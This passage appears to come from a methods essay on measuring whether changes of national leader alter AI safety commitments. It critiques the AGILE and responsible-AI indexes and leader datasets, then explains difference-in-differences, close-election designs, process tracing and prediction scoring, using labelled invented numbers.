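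The AGILE index comes from several research institutes in Beijing. Its total score is a poor measure of safety commitments because it averages governance with AI research, infrastructure and industry. A study that used the total to test whether powerful countries regulate more would have measures of power on both sides of the comparison.

The separate legal scores are more useful, though Zeng and colleagues treat a binding executive order the same as a statute. A country gets 100 points if it has a general AI law in force, and 50 if it is still preparing a law or has passed one that is not yet in force. This scoring ignores that an executive order is easier to revoke than a statute, as Biden's order showed. The United States fell from first place to second, behind China, in the 2025 edition, and Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to the revocation. Yet their scoring guide still uses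 the United States as its example of a country with 100 points.

AGILE also measures participation in nine international texts and initiatives, among them the Bletchley and Paris declarations and the first two summits on military AI. The list omits the Seoul leaders' declaration and the American declaration on military AI. The United States joined both and China joined neither, so adding them would help the American score. *Report ranks nation second after US* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) describes another index, which put the United States first and China second in July 2026. Policy had changed since the AGILE ranking, but two indexes that use different variables could rank countries differently even if it had not.

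The Global Index on Responsible AI covers the most countries and measures implementation better. Researchers in each country looked for laws, policies and government programmes, and recorded whether each policy was binding, whether it exempted defence and security, and whether it had a budget and a body to carry it out (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, 2026). However, safety and security is only one of 17 policy topics, and no indicator covers international cooperation. The total score also reflects conditions such as the rule of law and the price of devices.

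The evidence that Adeleke and colleagues collected runs from 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, to 30 September 2025. Each country gets one score for those 23 months, so the American score mixes Biden with Trump and the British score mixes Sunak with Starmer. The evidence is archived, so a researcher could date each policy and assign it to the right leader. Adeleke and colleagues also changed their method so much that total scores should not be compared with those of the first edition. For 14 indicators, including safety, they do allow comparisons of whether a policy exists and how enforceable it is.

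A yes-or-no measure of commitment would be nearly useless for comparing countries, because almost all of them have made some commitment. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) reports one for about 126 of 135 governments, or 93%. Implementation varies more, with evidence of it in 55% of cases where a policy was active.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* is the closest candidate for a regular series, with metrics for each year from 2023 to 2025. But these metrics measure respect for democratic values, so a government could score well without testing any frontier models.

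Two of the leader datasets stop too early. The latest version of *Archigos. A Data Base on Leaders 1875* ends on 31 December 2015, so it includes only Xi and Modi among the seven American, British, Chinese and Indian leaders above. LEAD includes none of them. *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer dataset with the dates of each term, the leader's party and the type of exit. It defines a leader loosely, as someone at or near the top, so a country with both a president and a prime minister may have several entries for the same day. A researcher would need to decide which of the two controls AI policy.

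### A worked example

In an invented example, a country's commitments score 6 out of 8 before a new leader takes office and 2 a year later. Over the same period, the average score of similar countries that kept their leaders falls from 6 to 4, perhaps because every government has become keener on growth.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with a new leader | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| Similar countries without one | 6 | 4 | −2 |
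| Difference | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The country lost 4 points, but it would probably have lost 2 of them anyway. The estimated effect of the change of leader is therefore (2 − 6) − (4 − 6) = −2. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without a new leader, the country's score would have fallen by as much as the scores of the comparison countries. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the scores moved together in earlier years. Here are two possible histories for the same country.

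| | Two years before | Just before | A year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar countries | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Country with a new leader, history A | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Country with a new leader, history B | 8 | 6 | 2 |

In history A the scores moved together until the new leader arrived, which supports the estimate. In history B the country had already lost 2 points while the other countries' scores had not changed. If it kept losing 2 points more than they did, the new leader made no difference. A real comparison would need scores from more than one earlier period. Even if those scores matched perfectly, a separate event in the same month as the handover, such as a scandal at the country's largest AI company, could still have affected the country's score.

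The comparison countries must also be unaffected by the new leader. Suppose they would have fallen to 5, but the new leader's government put pressure on them and they fell to 4. The country would also have reached 5 without the new leader, so the true effect is −3, but the method compares the country with 4 and underestimates the effect. This is a serious problem for studies of Trump because he influences other governments.

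An average can also hide how much countries vary. If four comparison countries fell by 0, 1, 3 and 4 points, their average fall is 2, but one of them fell as much as the country with the new leader. A researcher can judge the result by repeating the calculation as if each comparison country in turn had the new leader. With five countries, the one with the new leader would show the largest change one time in five by chance alone. Meeting the conventional standard of one in 20 would take at least 20 countries in total.

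The estimate of −2 covers the whole handover, including any change of party. To isolate the leader's effect, researchers would still have to compare handovers within a party, such as Starmer to Burnham, with those that brought a new party to power.

### Why the sample is so small

The United States and China, the two leading AI countries, have had only one change of leader between them since the Bletchley summit, from Biden to Trump. No other country is similar enough to the United States to serve as a comparison. Researchers sometimes use a weighted average of several countries whose combined past scores match those of the country being studied, but no mix of Britain, France and Japan has an AI industry like America's.

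More signatures do not necessarily provide more independent evidence, because governments make many decisions together. If the EU's members count as one, the 58 states on the Paris list represent at most 32 separate decisions. Laws have the same problem. Adams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries gained between the two editions of their index. Researchers should count the EU once, or at least treat its members as a single cluster when calculating uncertainty.

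Even a larger sample would not remove the selection effect that arises when voters or parties choose leaders for their views.

### Ways around these limits

Close elections are the nearest thing to choosing leaders at random. When a candidate wins by a fraction of a percentage point, bad weather could have changed the winner, so the places where each type of candidate narrowly won should be alike on average. Researchers could compare AI policy where a supporter of strict rules narrowly won with policy where one narrowly lost. They would need dozens of such contests, which national elections cannot provide, but races for American governor and state legislature might over several election years. The comparison still could not separate the effect of supporting strict rules from that of other differences between the two types of candidate, including party. State races would also leave out international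 agreements, such as one with China, because governors cannot sign them.

When a leader leaves office unexpectedly, voters do not cause the change. No major AI power has had a recent case, but Namibia's president, Hage Geingob, died in February 2024 and Vietnam's party leader, Nguyen Phu Trong, died in July 2024. Researchers could compare later changes in each country's AI policy with changes in its neighbours' policies. They could also study technology ministers who left because of illness or a scandal unrelated to AI. This would provide more cases, but less evidence about the effect of who holds the top office.

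Statements from before a leader took office also help with selection. Those from before the campaign are best, because the speaker had less reason to court voters or donors. Two people should score the statements independently, without seeing the speaker's name or later policy. Otherwise, a scorer who knows that Trump revoked Biden's order may read hostility to regulation into an ambiguous remark from 2019. Early statements still cannot show whether a party chose the leader because of those views, so researchers should also score the party's other leading candidates. If all the candidates agreed, the choice of leader probably mattered little.

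When there are too few cases for statistics, researchers can study one decision closely through documents and interviews, a method called process tracing. They first write down what evidence they would expect to find if each explanation were true. The removal of the AI bill from the King's Speech in 2024 would be a good case. If industry pressure was the cause, ministers should have heard companies' objections before the bill was cut from the drafts. If Starmer's own doubts were the cause, there should be notes or messages in which he raised them. If officials merely ran out of time to write the bill, neither explanation is right. Failing to find documents is weaker evidence than finding them, because people often settle such matters by phone.

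Researchers can also register predictions before a summit, so that nobody can adjust a theory to fit the outcome. The Geneva summit in June 2027 is a good opportunity. The predictions should give the probability that each government will endorse the text, with separate probabilities for different possible texts, since the United States might endorse a statement on innovation but refuse one with risk thresholds.

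A simple way to score a prediction is to square the difference between the predicted probability of signing and the outcome, which is 1 if the government signs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one researcher thinks Trump's dislike of regulation will decide the outcome and gives a 30% chance that the United States signs a text with thresholds. Another expects the incidents of 2026 to matter more and gives 80%. If the United States signs, the first researcher scores 0.49 and the second 0.04. If it does not, they score 0.09 and 0.64.

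The same researchers could make predictions for dozens of governments in Geneva and again for the G20 in Manchester that November, since one signature would not settle the argument. The most informative cases would be those where the explanations predict different outcomes. Almost any theory would predict that the EU will sign, so a correct prediction about the EU would be weak evidence for any one of them.
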